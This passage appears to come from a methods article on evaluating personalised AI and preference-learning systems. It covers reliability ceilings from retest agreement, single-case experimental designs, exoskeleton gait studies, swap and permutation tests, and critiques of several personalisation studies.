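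Agreement was 74% when the participant had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". We would expect a difference in this direction, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, even if we treat all 75 comparisons as independent. The researchers also selected pairs in which the personal information made a substantial difference, so agreement could well be lower for replies that are more alike.

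### The reliability ceiling

If people contradict themselves, no system can predict all their answers. The reliability ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach, given that inconsistency. We can estimate this ceiling from test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again.

Suppose a person has a stable preference between two options and each answer matches it with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. Two independent answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so the expected agreement is

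A = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

For A = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and q is 0.80. Even a perfect model of the person's preferences would predict only 80% of the recorded answers correctly.

This assumes that q is the same for every item. If q varies, the ceiling is the average of q, and the agreement is the average of q² + (1 − q)². For any q between 0.5 and 1, q² + (1 − q)² is no greater than q, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement, 0.68. The ceiling is also at most 0.80, because q² + (1 − q)² is convex. Varying q around the same average can only raise the agreement, so an average above 0.80 would give an agreement above 0.68.

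At the lower limit, the person has a firm preference on 36% of the items and always reports it, but tosses a coin for the other 64%. Agreement is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68, and no predictor can do better. At the upper limit, the person has a preference on every item but misreports it a fifth of the time. A single retest can't distinguish these two people, although one has no preference on most of the items. Ten repeats could, because the first person would give the same answer all ten times on about 36% of items, and the second on about 11%.

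| First answer | Same reply preferred three days later | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 59% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 74% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 68% | 80% |

A system's accuracy should be compared with this ceiling. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicted 72.8% of choices by people it had not trained on, counting only those who had called one reply "much better". That leaves little room for improvement if the ceiling is between 74% and 85%, though it looks mediocre compared with 100%.

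These estimates depend on several assumptions. If participants remembered their first answers, both the agreement rate and the ceiling would be too high. If they changed their minds during the three days, the calculation would count the change as noise. The formula also allows only two answers, but participants could call the replies "about the same". All 75 first answers favoured one reply, so a tie the second time counted as a failure to agree. If ten of the 24 failures were ties, agreement on the remaining comparisons would be 78% and the highest possible ceiling would be 88%.

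The sample is also very small. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 77%, so the highest possible ceiling could be between just under 70% and about 87%. This interval is too narrow, because calculating it assumes that the 75 comparisons are independent, but they came from only ten people.

A user case study needs a separate ceiling for each person, meaning the highest accuracy any system could reach in predicting their answers. For example, a system might predict 70% of the choices of two users, one of whom gives the same answer 90% of the time when retested and the other 60%. The first user's ceiling is at least 90%, so the system has missed a lot about them. The second user's ceiling is at most 72%, so the system has learned nearly everything it could from their answers. Without a retest, the two results would look equally good.

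*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people want robots to behave, checked whether participants gave the same answers twice. The researchers recruited 20 people, kept the ten whose questionnaire answers differed most, and repeated 20 of the 1,800 scenarios for each of them without telling them. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of a person's consistency, since the standard error at 80% agreement is nine percentage points. The researchers gave less consistent people less weight in the overall score, which makes the average less noisy but hides poor performance on the people who are hardest to predict. Reporting each person's self-agreement beside the system's score for them would avoid this problem.

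### Repeated moral choices

Researchers who study moral judgement have collected longer series of repeats. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, including six that appeared in every session with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled.

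On cases where almost everyone favoured the same patient, participants in the larger study departed from their usual answer no more than about 1% of the time. On controversial cases, participants across both studies did so 10% to 18% of the time. Accidental selections are unlikely to explain the higher rate, because the larger study asked people to confirm every choice and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials.

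Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people gave their own most common answer, which estimates q rather than how often two answers agree. In the larger study, people did so 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial cases, so two answers by the same person would agree at least about 76% of the time. The measure somewhat overstates the consistency of inconsistent people. Someone who tossed a coin in all ten sessions would score about 62% on average, because one of the answers usually comes up more than five times.

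These results make it hard to test whether a system fits different individuals. People are most consistent on the cases that everyone answers alike, but those cases don't show how one person differs from another. People are less consistent on the cases that do, which limits how accurately any system can predict their answers. A test made up mostly of cases that everyone answers alike could therefore produce high accuracy for every user without showing that the system had learned anything about them as individuals.

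In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate noise from real changes of mind among 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of kidney choices. Depending on the case, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the time between two of a person's sessions, the less the two models' predictions matched. If each answer were a fixed preference plus random error, the interval would make no difference, so at least some people had changed how they decided.

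Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. But choices alone may not show why a person changed. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it is morally irrelevant, or may be ignoring it to get through 60 cases faster.

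People whose answers change are harder to predict. For participants with unstable answers and unstable models, the error rate was 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants, and it grew over time. The sample may understate the problem, since only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

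### Written preferences after two years

People's general statements about what they want seem to last much longer than their choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues showed returning contributors the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written nearly two years earlier, in 2023. Of these contributors, 92.0% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% over the same period.

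However, 46.8% edited their description when they had the chance. The average edit distance, the number of characters a person would have to add, delete or replace, was 121, or roughly a sentence. Kirk and colleagues also grouped the preferences in the descriptions by theme. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

The 92% is not comparable with the 68% from the three-day retest, because the participants in *PRISM-X* had their old descriptions in front of them and only had to say whether they still agreed. Wu's experiment suggests that people readily accept a text presented as their own choice. Writing a new description before seeing the old one would have been a harder test. General statements are also easier to stand by than particular choices. Someone can want accurate and concise answers for two years and still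 change their mind from one day to the next about whether a particular reply is too long.

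## How is a study of a few dissimilar users run?

Once researchers know how consistent a person's answers are, they can test whether a system has learned from them. One way is a single-case experiment, a method used in medicine and psychology that tests each person separately. The usual trial gives two groups different treatments and compares the average results. That works poorly for a few people who want different things, because the average may describe none of them.

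### Each person as their own control

A single-case experiment measures the same person repeatedly under two or more conditions. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) describes one with four teenagers who had type 1 diabetes and needed to test their blood sugar four times a day. For the first five days, the teenagers only recorded their tests. For the next five, they earned vouchers for testing as often as recommended, and for the last five, they got no vouchers. They averaged 1.7 tests a day before the vouchers, 5.7 with them and 3.1 after they stopped.

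A doctor's appointment could explain why one teenager started testing more, but not why testing fell again when the vouchers stopped or why all four teenagers followed the same pattern. Testing did not fall all the way back to 1.7, so the effect of the vouchers may have carried over into the final five days, a common problem with these designs.

A single-case study is an experiment if the researcher controls the conditions. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, contrast this with an observational case study, in which the researcher records how someone's behaviour develops without intervening. They recommend randomising the conditions wherever possible, which means randomly assigning occasions to treatments, rather than people as in a group trial. For a preference-learning system, an occasion might be a task, and the treatments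 might be the personalised model and the generic one.

Random order matters because people get tired, or better at the task, during a study. A user who always tried the generic model first might prefer the personalised one only because they had learned how to ask. A random order can still put all the generic tasks first, so researchers often forbid more than two or three occasions in a row under the same condition. They can also randomise within blocks. In a narcolepsy experiment that Tanious and Onghena describe, one person took three drugs over 15 days, taking each drug once in every three-day block, in random order.

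Randomisation also provides a statistical test for a single person. Suppose a user rates the results of six tasks, three done with the personalised model and three with the generic one. The models can be used in 20 possible orders. If the choice of model doesn't affect this user's ratings, the six ratings would have been the same in any of those orders. The researcher can therefore keep the ratings fixed, recalculate the difference between the models for each order, and count how many orders give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If only the actual order does, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

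The smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of possible orders, so a design with fewer than 20 orders cannot reach 0.05, however large the effect. If a user does six tasks, three with each model, and no model may be used three times in a row, there are 14 possible orders and the minimum is 0.07. Tanious and Onghena give an example with this structure, in which a woman took a hormone supplement during three menstrual cycles and a placebo during three others. Her mood was slightly worse on the supplement and the p-value was 0.79, but even the most extreme possible result would not have been significant. Twelve tasks split evenly between two models, without the restriction on repeats, would allow 924 orders.

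Researchers then repeat the experiment with other people. Dallery and colleagues put the typical number at around six, though some studies have 40 or more. They distinguish direct replication, which repeats the same experiment with several people who have the same problem, from systematic replication, which changes the population, the setting or the behaviour. A study of dissimilar users combines elements of both, because the procedure stays the same but the people want different things. If the system fails for one of them, that may show where the method stops working. A significant difference between group averages would not show how many people had benefited.

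### Steps in a preference study

Researchers who want dissimilar users can select them before fitting any model, as those behind *RobotEQ 3.0* did. Selecting them afterwards makes it too easy to pick the people for whom the system worked. The study itself then has five steps:

1. Elicit each person's preferences by the same procedure.
2. Fit a model to that person's answers.
3. Freeze the model. If it keeps learning during the test, its later predictions will depend on earlier test answers, and the results will not describe any one version of it.
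4. Test the model on held-out comparisons without announcing that a test has begun. People who know they are evaluating the system may judge more carefully, or more kindly, than they did before.
5. Report the result for every person, including those for whom the system failed.

The number of held-out comparisons determines how much the study can show about each person. If a model's predictions are no better than coin tosses, it will get four out of four right with probability 0.0625 and five out of five with probability 0.031. Five is therefore the fewest that can give a significant result for one person at the usual 0.05 level. But a model that correctly predicts 80% of someone's choices would get all five right only about a third of the time. With 20 comparisons, 15 correct predictions would be significant, and the same model would get at least 15 right about 80% of the time.

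### Six people in an exoskeleton

In an early study, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), six able-bodied volunteers walked in a motorised exoskeleton while a method called LineCoSpar searched for the gait each found most comfortable. None had worn an exoskeleton before, so the researchers could not have selected them for having different tastes in gaits.

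The gaits varied in six parameters: step length, step duration, step width, maximum step height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Ten values for each would give a million combinations. The earlier method, CoSpar, updated its estimate for every combination after each trial, which was slow with four parameters and impractical with five or more.

LineCoSpar avoids this by considering only a small part of the space at a time. In each trial, it draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility so far. It then updates a Gaussian process model of the wearer's utility only for points on that line and gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. It chooses the next gait by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one possible utility function at random from the updated model and picking the gait that scores highest under it. Gaits with uncertain utilities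 sometimes score highest, so the method keeps exploring, but it returns increasingly often to the gaits the wearer seems to like.

After each trial, the wearer said whether they preferred the new gait, the previous one, or neither. They could also suggest changes, which the model treated as implied choices. Over 30 trials, each person could give up to 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. After an hour of setup, the walking took about another hour. In simulations with six parameters, the method had found good gaits within about 20 trials when given both choices and suggestions.

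Tucker and colleagues then had each person compare the gait with their highest estimated utility against four random gaits, without telling them that this phase was different. The table shows how often each person preferred their predicted best gait. It also gives that gait's step length, as one example of how the predicted gaits differed between people.

| User | Step length of predicted best gait | Hidden comparisons won |
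|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 cm | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 2 | 13.6 cm | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 3 | 13.7 cm | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 4 | 12.7 cm | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 5 | 16.1 cm | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 6 | 17.7 cm | 4 of 4 (100%) |

No single user's result is significant, because coin tosses would produce a perfect score 1 time in 16. Across all users, the predicted gaits won 20 of 24 comparisons. The chance of at least 20 wins from independent coin tosses is about 0.0008, so the combined result looks like strong evidence that the method learned something.

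However, the comparisons were not independent. The test had six walks, and four used random gaits, so the predicted best gait can have appeared in only two. Each of those two walks must have been used in two comparisons. If a wearer stumbled on one of them, the predicted best gait could have lost both comparisons.

The 0.0008 has a more basic problem. Suppose LineCoSpar had learned nothing, but the wearer had firm preferences. The "predicted best" gait would be another random gait, and each of the five gaits tested would be equally likely to be the wearer's favourite. Its chance of winning all four comparisons would be 1/5, not 1/16. Every score from zero to four would be equally likely for each person, and the chance of at least 20 wins across six people would be 210/15,625, or about 0.013. This is still reasonable evidence that the method did better than chance, but much weaker evidence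 than 0.0008 suggests.

Comparing against random gaits is also a weak test. If most people dislike certain extreme gaits, a method could win many of the comparisons by learning to avoid them, without learning anything about the individual. A harder test would compare against a gait that suits people in general, or against another user's predicted best gait.

User 4's predicted best gait lost three of its four comparisons, so the method appears to have worked badly for this person. The overall success rate of 83% would have hidden this. Four comparisons are too few to establish the failure, since chance alone would produce a result this bad or worse 5/16 of the time. They also don't show what went wrong. User 4 may have answered inconsistently, or the search may have settled on a poor gait. A beginner's idea of comfort could also change during an hour of walking, which would make the early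 answers out of date by the time of the test. Repeating some early comparisons at the end would have helped tell these explanations apart.

The predicted best gaits varied widely among the six volunteers, with step lengths covering almost the whole permitted range of 8 to 18 cm. This variation could reflect chance as well as different preferences. Each search started from random gaits and explored different parts of the space, so two searches with the same person might also have ended in different places. Running the procedure twice with one or two of the volunteers would have shown how much of the variation was due to chance.

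### Opposed preferences for stability

Tucker and colleagues then looked for an explanation of the differences. In a statically stable gait, the body's centre of mass stays over the feet on the ground, so the walker could stop at any moment without falling. In a more dynamic gait, balance depends on continuing to move. The researchers concluded that all six people except user 5 preferred dynamic gaits.

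The researchers predicted preferences with cost functions, which are formulas that score each gait. A lower score predicts that people will prefer the gait. The "static" cost is the squared distance between the centre of mass and the centre of pressure under the feet. The "dynamic" cost is the squared distance between the swinging foot and the place where it should land. A third cost combines four terms, including the dynamic one. To test this third cost on each user, the researchers fitted the weights of its terms to the other five users' answers. The table gives the share of each person's preferences that each cost predicted correctly.

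| User | Dynamic cost | Static cost | Combined cost, fitted to the other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 75% | 87.5% |

User 5 is the only outlier on the combined cost. The dynamic cost does no better than chance for user 3, and it predicts only 37.5% of user 6's preferences, while the static cost predicts 75%. Only users 1, 2 and 4 fit the description of people who prefer dynamic gaits, although the researchers also credit the dynamic cost with capturing five people's preferences.

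The two costs must have agreed on at least three-quarters of user 2's comparisons, so a gait can evidently do well on both, although Tucker and colleagues also describe the costs as directly opposed. If the costs always ranked gaits in opposite orders, one would be right whenever the other was wrong, and each user's two percentages would add up to 100, but user 2's add up to 175.

The contrast between users 1 and 5 is the best-supported part of the claim, but it rests on very few answers. The researchers fitted and compared the costs using the same hidden comparisons they had used to test LineCoSpar. The paper describes four of these per person, which should give percentages in steps of 25, and does not explain where figures such as 12.5% come from. Even if each person had eight comparisons, user 6's scores of 37.5% and 75% would mean three and six correct predictions. That isn't enough to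 classify user 6 as preferring static gaits either. A proper test would use the costs to predict each person's preferences before collecting new comparisons.

### Other tests for exoskeleton users

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* tested LineCoSpar's predecessor differently. Three people each completed 20 trials in which only the step length varied. They then walked with the lengths that the model rated best, middling and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked the lengths as the model had predicted. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/6 for one person and 1/216 for all three. Ranking these lengths is easier than picking the best of several good gaits, because the best and the worst should feel very different. But it checks whether the model can order gaits across the whole range, which a comparison with random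 gaits does not.

*ROIAL* extended this to four parameters. To find a comfortable gait quickly, LineCoSpar concentrates its trials on promising ones. It therefore learns little about the gaits a person dislikes, and two people's models may cover different parts of the space. ROIAL instead chooses the gaits whose ratings should be most informative about the person's preferences as a whole, while trying to avoid those that feel unsafe or very uncomfortable. This gives less detail about the region around the best gait but makes it easier to compare people.

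Three people each did 30 training trials followed by ten hidden test trials, none of which repeated a gait from training. At least two of the test gaits came from each of the predicted categories "bad", "neutral" and "good", and the researchers chose the other four at random. This spread makes the test more informative than one using only gaits predicted to be good. To protect the wearers, the researchers left out gaits in the lowest predicted category, "very bad". This was reasonable, but it means the study did not test whether those predictions were correct.

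All three people strongly disliked gaits with the lowest pelvic pitch and roll, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The shared dislike is a reason to be cautious about the LineCoSpar results, because avoiding those gaits would have been enough to beat some of the random ones. The disagreement is better evidence that people need different settings, but it comes from only three people, and each model had learned from fewer than 2% of the 1,750 possible gaits.

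### What interviews add

A researcher can also study a few people mainly to understand them. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) followed three people for three or four days as they used Ditto, a prototype that generates a small interface for whatever task the user describes. One participant made a tool for comparing how researchers in two fields argue in their papers, another made a projection of the American bond market, and the third made a course in pastry making. To find out what the user wants, Ditto places prompts in these interfaces, such as a question to answer, a choice of layouts or a highlighted value to correct.

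The researchers wanted to learn how each person liked to be asked. All three participants had taken part in an earlier study of 12 people, and each completed six or seven sessions in this one. Ditto treated everyone alike for the first three sessions. The researchers then used each person's behaviour and survey answers to build a profile of their preferences, including how noticeable the prompts should be and how often they should appear. Ditto used this profile from the fourth session and updated it after each session.

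To check whether people's own histories were informative, Kim and colleagues predicted each person's later responses from their first three sessions and compared these predictions with ones based on everyone's data together. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. When predicting whether each of the three people would respond to a prompt, the personal predictions scored 0.25, 0.16 and 0.26, while the pooled predictions scored 0.28, 0.17 and 0.24. For two people, their own history was no more useful than a constant guess of 50%. For the other person, the pooled predictions were almost as accurate as the personal ones.

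Personal history predicted how people felt about the prompts better than the pooled data did. P2 said she was glad of every prompt she rated in the later sessions. Her own history had predicted this, but the pooled data had not. P8's later ratings averaged −0.40, where negative values meant annoyance. His own history predicted −0.50, and the pooled data predicted +0.10. These results are encouraging, but someone who always gives the same answer is easy to predict from their own history.

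The interviews showed why responses were a poor guide to whether participants valued the prompts. P2 responded to only about half of them but found it reassuring to see what the system was asking. A system that learned from her behaviour alone might have inferred that she wanted fewer prompts. In the earlier study, participants rated the prompts they ignored about as welcome (3.97 out of 5 on average) as those they used (3.98). Some had looked at the alternatives and decided that they preferred what they already had, so a prompt can help someone confirm a preference even when this doesn't show in their recorded choices.

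P8 tended to rate the prompts negatively but told the researchers that he wanted more questions, because he "didn't know whether or not it was actually looking to the internet". Questions were one way to check what the system was doing. He wanted more for research and for tasks involving personal data, and fewer when he was happy to leave the decisions to the system. Six sessions on different tasks would not have been enough to infer this rule from his behaviour.

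The study is much weaker evidence that the profiles improved the interfaces. Each person had sessions without a profile first, then sessions with one, and never switched back. P8 thought the system had begun responding to his feedback around the third day, but by then he had also had more practice and was working on different tasks. All three participants broadly agreed with their profiles when the researchers showed them, but Wu's results on choice blindness are a reason not to rely on that agreement.

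Interviews can still suggest what to test next. If P8 understands his own reasons, he should want fewer questions from an interface that clearly shows when it has searched the web. Kim and colleagues could test this with a single-case experiment in which they turn that display on and off in random order over a dozen sessions and record how many questions he requests in each.

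## What comparison shows that a system has learned the individual?

As with an average gain, what a few users' preference for a personalised model reveals depends on the alternative they compared it with.

### Four alternatives

The table lists four alternatives, from the least informative to the most.

| Personalised model compared with | What a clear win rules out | What could still explain the win |
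|---|---|---|
| Random output | The system learned nothing useful | It avoids what almost everyone dislikes |
| A generic model | The model as released would serve the user just as well | Training made the replies better for everyone |
| A pooled model | Training on everyone's data would serve the user just as well | The two models differ in method or amount of data |
| Another user's personalised model | The method improves every user's model in the same way | This user's model happens to be better for everyone |

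A generic model is usually harder to beat than the random gaits in Tucker and colleagues' exoskeleton study, but a system may still beat it for reasons unrelated to the user's own data. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, participants preferred personalised replies to non-personalised ones in 62% of comparisons, even though the system had none of their data and had personalised the replies to synthetic personas.

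Comparison with a pooled model, as in *PRISM-X*, accounts for tastes that most people share, but the pooled model has often learned from far more choices than any one person can supply. A personalised model trained on a few dozen choices might lose the comparison because its replies are worse in general, even if it has correctly learned what its user wants.

Comparing a user's personalised model with another user's avoids this difficulty. The same method produced both models, ideally from the same amount of feedback, so the main difference is whose feedback it was. The researcher has to ask both users which model they prefer, because if user 1 prefers their own, it may simply be the better model, in which case user 2 would prefer it too.

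### The swap test

In a swap test, each user compares the two models without knowing which is theirs. Let u_ij be the utility that user i gets from model j, and suppose that

u_ij = a_i + b_j, plus m when i = j.

Here a_i is how favourably user i judges everything, b_j is how good model j is for people in general, and m is the extra value of a model fitted to the user. User 1's preference for model 1 over model 2 is

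u₁₁ − u₁₂ = (a₁ + b₁ + m) − (a₁ + b₂) = b₁ − b₂ + m.

User 2's preference for model 1 over model 2 is

u₂₁ − u₂₂ = (a₂ + b₁) − (a₂ + b₂ + m) = b₁ − b₂ − m.

Each user's baseline cancels within their own comparison. Subtracting the second line from the first also removes the difference in general quality:

(u₁₁ − u₁₂) − (u₂₁ − u₂₂) = 2m.

If the extra value differs between the users, the result is the sum of their two values, so m is the average.

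Suppose user 1 picks their own model in 90% of trials and user 2 picks their own in 30%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in utility is the logit of the choice probability p, ln[p/(1 − p)]. User 1's preference for their own model is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, and user 2's is ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. Adding them gives 2m ≈ 1.35, so m is about 0.67. The gap in general quality, b₁ − b₂, is about 1.52.

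| | User 1 picks own model | User 2 picks own model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 90% | 30% |
| Same quality gap, no personal fit | 82% | 18% |
| Same personal fit, no quality gap | 66% | 66% |

Both models therefore fit their own users to some extent, but user 1's model serves user 2 better than user 2's own does. This could happen if user 1 gave more feedback or gave it more carefully. On average, the users chose their own models 60% of the time, which hides this problem. Without any personal fit, the average would be 50% however much the models differed in quality, so 60% is a sign of fit, but it does not mean both users should keep their own models.

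This calculation assumes that the two users answer equally consistently. Suppose instead that there is no personal fit and both users prefer model 1 to the same degree. If user 2's answers are noisier, user 1 might pick model 1 in 90% of trials and user 2 in only 70%, the same percentages as in the example. Retesting each user would help distinguish these explanations. The problem disappears when each user picks their own model more than half the time, because noise can pull a person's choices towards 50% but cannot reverse their preference.

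A swap test also does not measure how much a user gains from personalisation. If two users want opposite things, the test compares each user's model with one trained to do what that user dislikes. Beating that model shows that the system distinguishes between the users, but a generic or pooled model might serve both nearly as well as their own models do. A study therefore needs the swap to test for personal fit and one of the other comparisons to test whether that fit benefits the user.

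### Matches that arise by chance

A swap test with two users can show a large m even if the system has learned nothing about either of them. If one user wants brief answers, the other wants detailed ones, and the system happens to produce one brief model and one detailed model, each user will get the model they like half the time. A thousand more trials with the same two users would not reveal that the match was accidental, because their preferences between the two models are real.

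A permutation test takes this into account. The researcher has every user judge every model, then adds up the utilities for each possible way of giving one model to each user. The total for any assignment is

Σa_i + Σb_j + m × (number of users who get their own model).

The first two terms are the same for every assignment, so general quality and personal baselines cancel here too. The p-value is the share of assignments whose total is at least as high as the correct assignment's.

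With three users, there are 6 possible assignments of models to users, so p cannot be below 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the correct assignment has the highest total. A study of three dissimilar users therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 level on this test, however strongly each user prefers their own model. With two users, the minimum is 1/2. With four users, there are 24 assignments and the minimum is about 0.04, but p rises to 0.08 if even one other assignment ties with the correct one.

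Having everyone judge every model is a lot of work for large groups, so the researcher can instead divide the users into pairs and run a swap test within each. If the models had no connection to their users, the chance that both members of a pair would prefer their own model would be at most 1/2. If both members did so in all five of five pairs, the result would have p ≤ 1/32, or about 0.03. This takes ten people instead of four, but each person only has to compare two models.

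The choice of which users to compare also matters. Two people with similar tastes should get similar models, so swapping their models would show little even if the system had learned both perfectly. Researchers who choose users with opposite tastes make personal fit easiest to detect, and should not expect as large a difference between two users picked at random.

### Merged models for contrasting personas

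Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, ran swap tests on a method that builds each user's model from shared expert models, each trained to do well on one measure, such as coherence or imagery in a story. The method uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight they give each measure, then averages the experts' parameters with those weights. With no choices to learn from, it weights all experts equally, and this equal mixture was the main baseline.

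With 100 choices from each simulated user, the personalised mixtures beat the equal one in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. Unequal weights helped, but this might be because some experts are more useful than others to everybody. The researchers therefore picked two pairs of contrasting simulated users for each task. In all six pairs, each simulated user preferred the model fitted to its own choices. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance at most 1 time in 64.

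This is good evidence that the method can turn different choices into suitably different models. It is weaker evidence that the method fits real people, because the same language model, following the same persona description, made the training choices and judged the results.

One of the researchers also did the test by hand with image captions, playing a picture-book persona and a magazine-editor persona in turn. The models' identities were hidden and their positions randomised.

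| Persona played | Alternative to the persona's own model | Own model won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | Magazine editor's model | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Magazine editor | Picture book's model | 93 | 3 | 4 |
| Picture book | Equal mixture | 44 | 8 | 48 |
| Magazine editor | Equal mixture | 84 | 7 | 9 |

Excluding ties, the first two rows give m ≈ 3.2 and a gap in general quality of less than 0.3, so almost all of the difference between the two models is personal fit. The third row shows why a swap can exaggerate the benefit. The picture-book model beat the other persona's model on 89 of 100 images but beat the equal mixture on only 44. Nearly half of the comparisons with the mixture were ties, and excluding them raises the win rate from 44% to 84.6%.

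The annotator knew the hypothesis, had supplied the training choices and was acting out both sets of preferences. Even with the models' names hidden, the annotator may often have been able to guess from a caption's style which model had written it. Two personas played by one person are also likely to be more consistent, and more clearly opposed, than two real users.

### Other people's examples and profiles

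A swap can also replace the data a system receives about a person. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a language model predicted how each trained evaluator would judge pairs of replies, using one, two, four or eight of that evaluator's earlier judgements as examples. The possible answers were "prefer A", "neutral" and "prefer B". The researchers repeated the predictions with examples from other evaluators.

| Examples given to the model | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
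|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Other evaluators' | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| The evaluator's own | 47.7% | 51.5% |

The first row covers all items, while the other two cover only the 84% that more than one evaluator had judged, so small differences between the first row and the others may not mean much. Still, other people's examples do not appear to have helped. On helpfulness, they may have made the model perform worse, which would explain why an evaluator's own examples beat other people's by 4.4 percentage points but beat no examples by only about two.

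On harmlessness, an evaluator's own examples gave no advantage when the model had one example, and an advantage of about four points when it had eight. The researchers take this growth as a sign of real personalisation, since more examples should reveal more about a person. But on helpfulness, the advantage was already four points with one example and hardly changed after that. Either more examples from the same person did not make the predictions more personal on that task, or one example was enough to show whatever the model could use.

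The researchers also compared the model with a rule that always predicts each evaluator's most common answer, a comparison that would suit many user case studies. Some evaluators chose "neutral" far more often than others, and a system could predict their answers fairly well without knowing anything about what they value in a reply. The model's predictions were not significantly better than the rule's on either task. In a swap test, such a habit can count as personal fit because it differs between people. Making evaluators choose between two outputs shown in random order removes the habit, but it also loses the neutral answers.

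The researchers also looked at items on which an evaluator had disagreed with the majority. The model predicted the evaluator's answer correctly in 36.7% of these cases for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. The researchers call this the decisive test because always predicting the majority's answer would score zero. But guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, so the model did only slightly better than chance. The comparison with other evaluators' examples is stronger evidence that the model had learned something individual.

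Hong and colleagues scrambled the user profiles given to the reward model that acted as a judge in *UXBench Pro*. The judge chose the non-personalised reply in 62.5% of comparisons without a profile and 54.8% with the user's true profile. Only part of this drop depended on whose profile the judge was given. Scrambling the profiles removed 57% of it, and the other 43% came from having any profile at all, even a wrong one. Matching the profile to the user accounted for 66% of the effect for users who often gave feedback of both kinds, but 34% for those who gave none.

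### Texts that contradict a pupil's profile

Researchers can also test a system by giving a few real users deliberately wrong personalisation. Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2024) did this in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*, with 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 at a school in Connecticut. Each pupil chose four times between two versions of a paragraph, which differed in features such as imagery or step-by-step explanation. The language model GPT-4 used these choices to write a profile of how the pupil liked to learn, and an opposite profile.

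GPT-4 then rewrote two further texts, following the true profile for 12 pupils and the opposite profile for the other 11. The pupils compared the rewritten texts with the same generic versions, without knowing which group they were in. Pupils with the true profile picked the rewritten text in 15 of 24 comparisons (63%), and those with the opposite profile picked it in 8 of 22 (36%). The one-sided p-value was 0.059, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold.

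Comparing the two groups is better than only asking whether pupils preferred personalised texts to generic ones. If rewriting had simply improved the texts, both groups should have preferred the rewritten versions. But the difference between the groups could still come from a taste that nearly everyone shares, because the second group's texts were based on opposite profiles rather than other pupils' profiles. If most pupils like imagery, for example, most true profiles will include it and most opposite profiles will exclude it, so the true-profile group will get the more popular kind of text. Giving the second group texts written for other pupils' true profiles would prevent this, because popular features would then be about equally common in both groups.

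At the end, each pupil saw both profiles and picked the one that described them better. Fourteen of the 23 chose the true profile, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.405). This does not show that the profiles were wrong, because a significant result required 17 correct choices. Even if each pupil had a 70% chance of recognising their profile, at least 17 would have chosen correctly only 44% of the time. Pupils of this age may also find it hard to recognise their tastes in an abstract description.

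The texts pupils had just read may also have influenced which profile they picked. Nine of the 12 pupils who had read texts matching their true profile picked that profile, compared with five of the 11 who had read texts matching the opposite one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that pupils may have had the features of those texts in mind when they chose. Asking about the profiles before showing the texts would have avoided this, though the profiles might then have influenced how pupils judged the texts.

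### Believing that a model is one's own

The swap test removes many biases, but not a user's preference for a model they believe is theirs. Let e be the extra value a user gives a model because they think it was made for them. If both users know which model is theirs, the calculation gives 2(m + e) instead of 2m, and m cannot be separated from e in the results. Blinding therefore matters even more in a swap test than in a comparison with a generic model.

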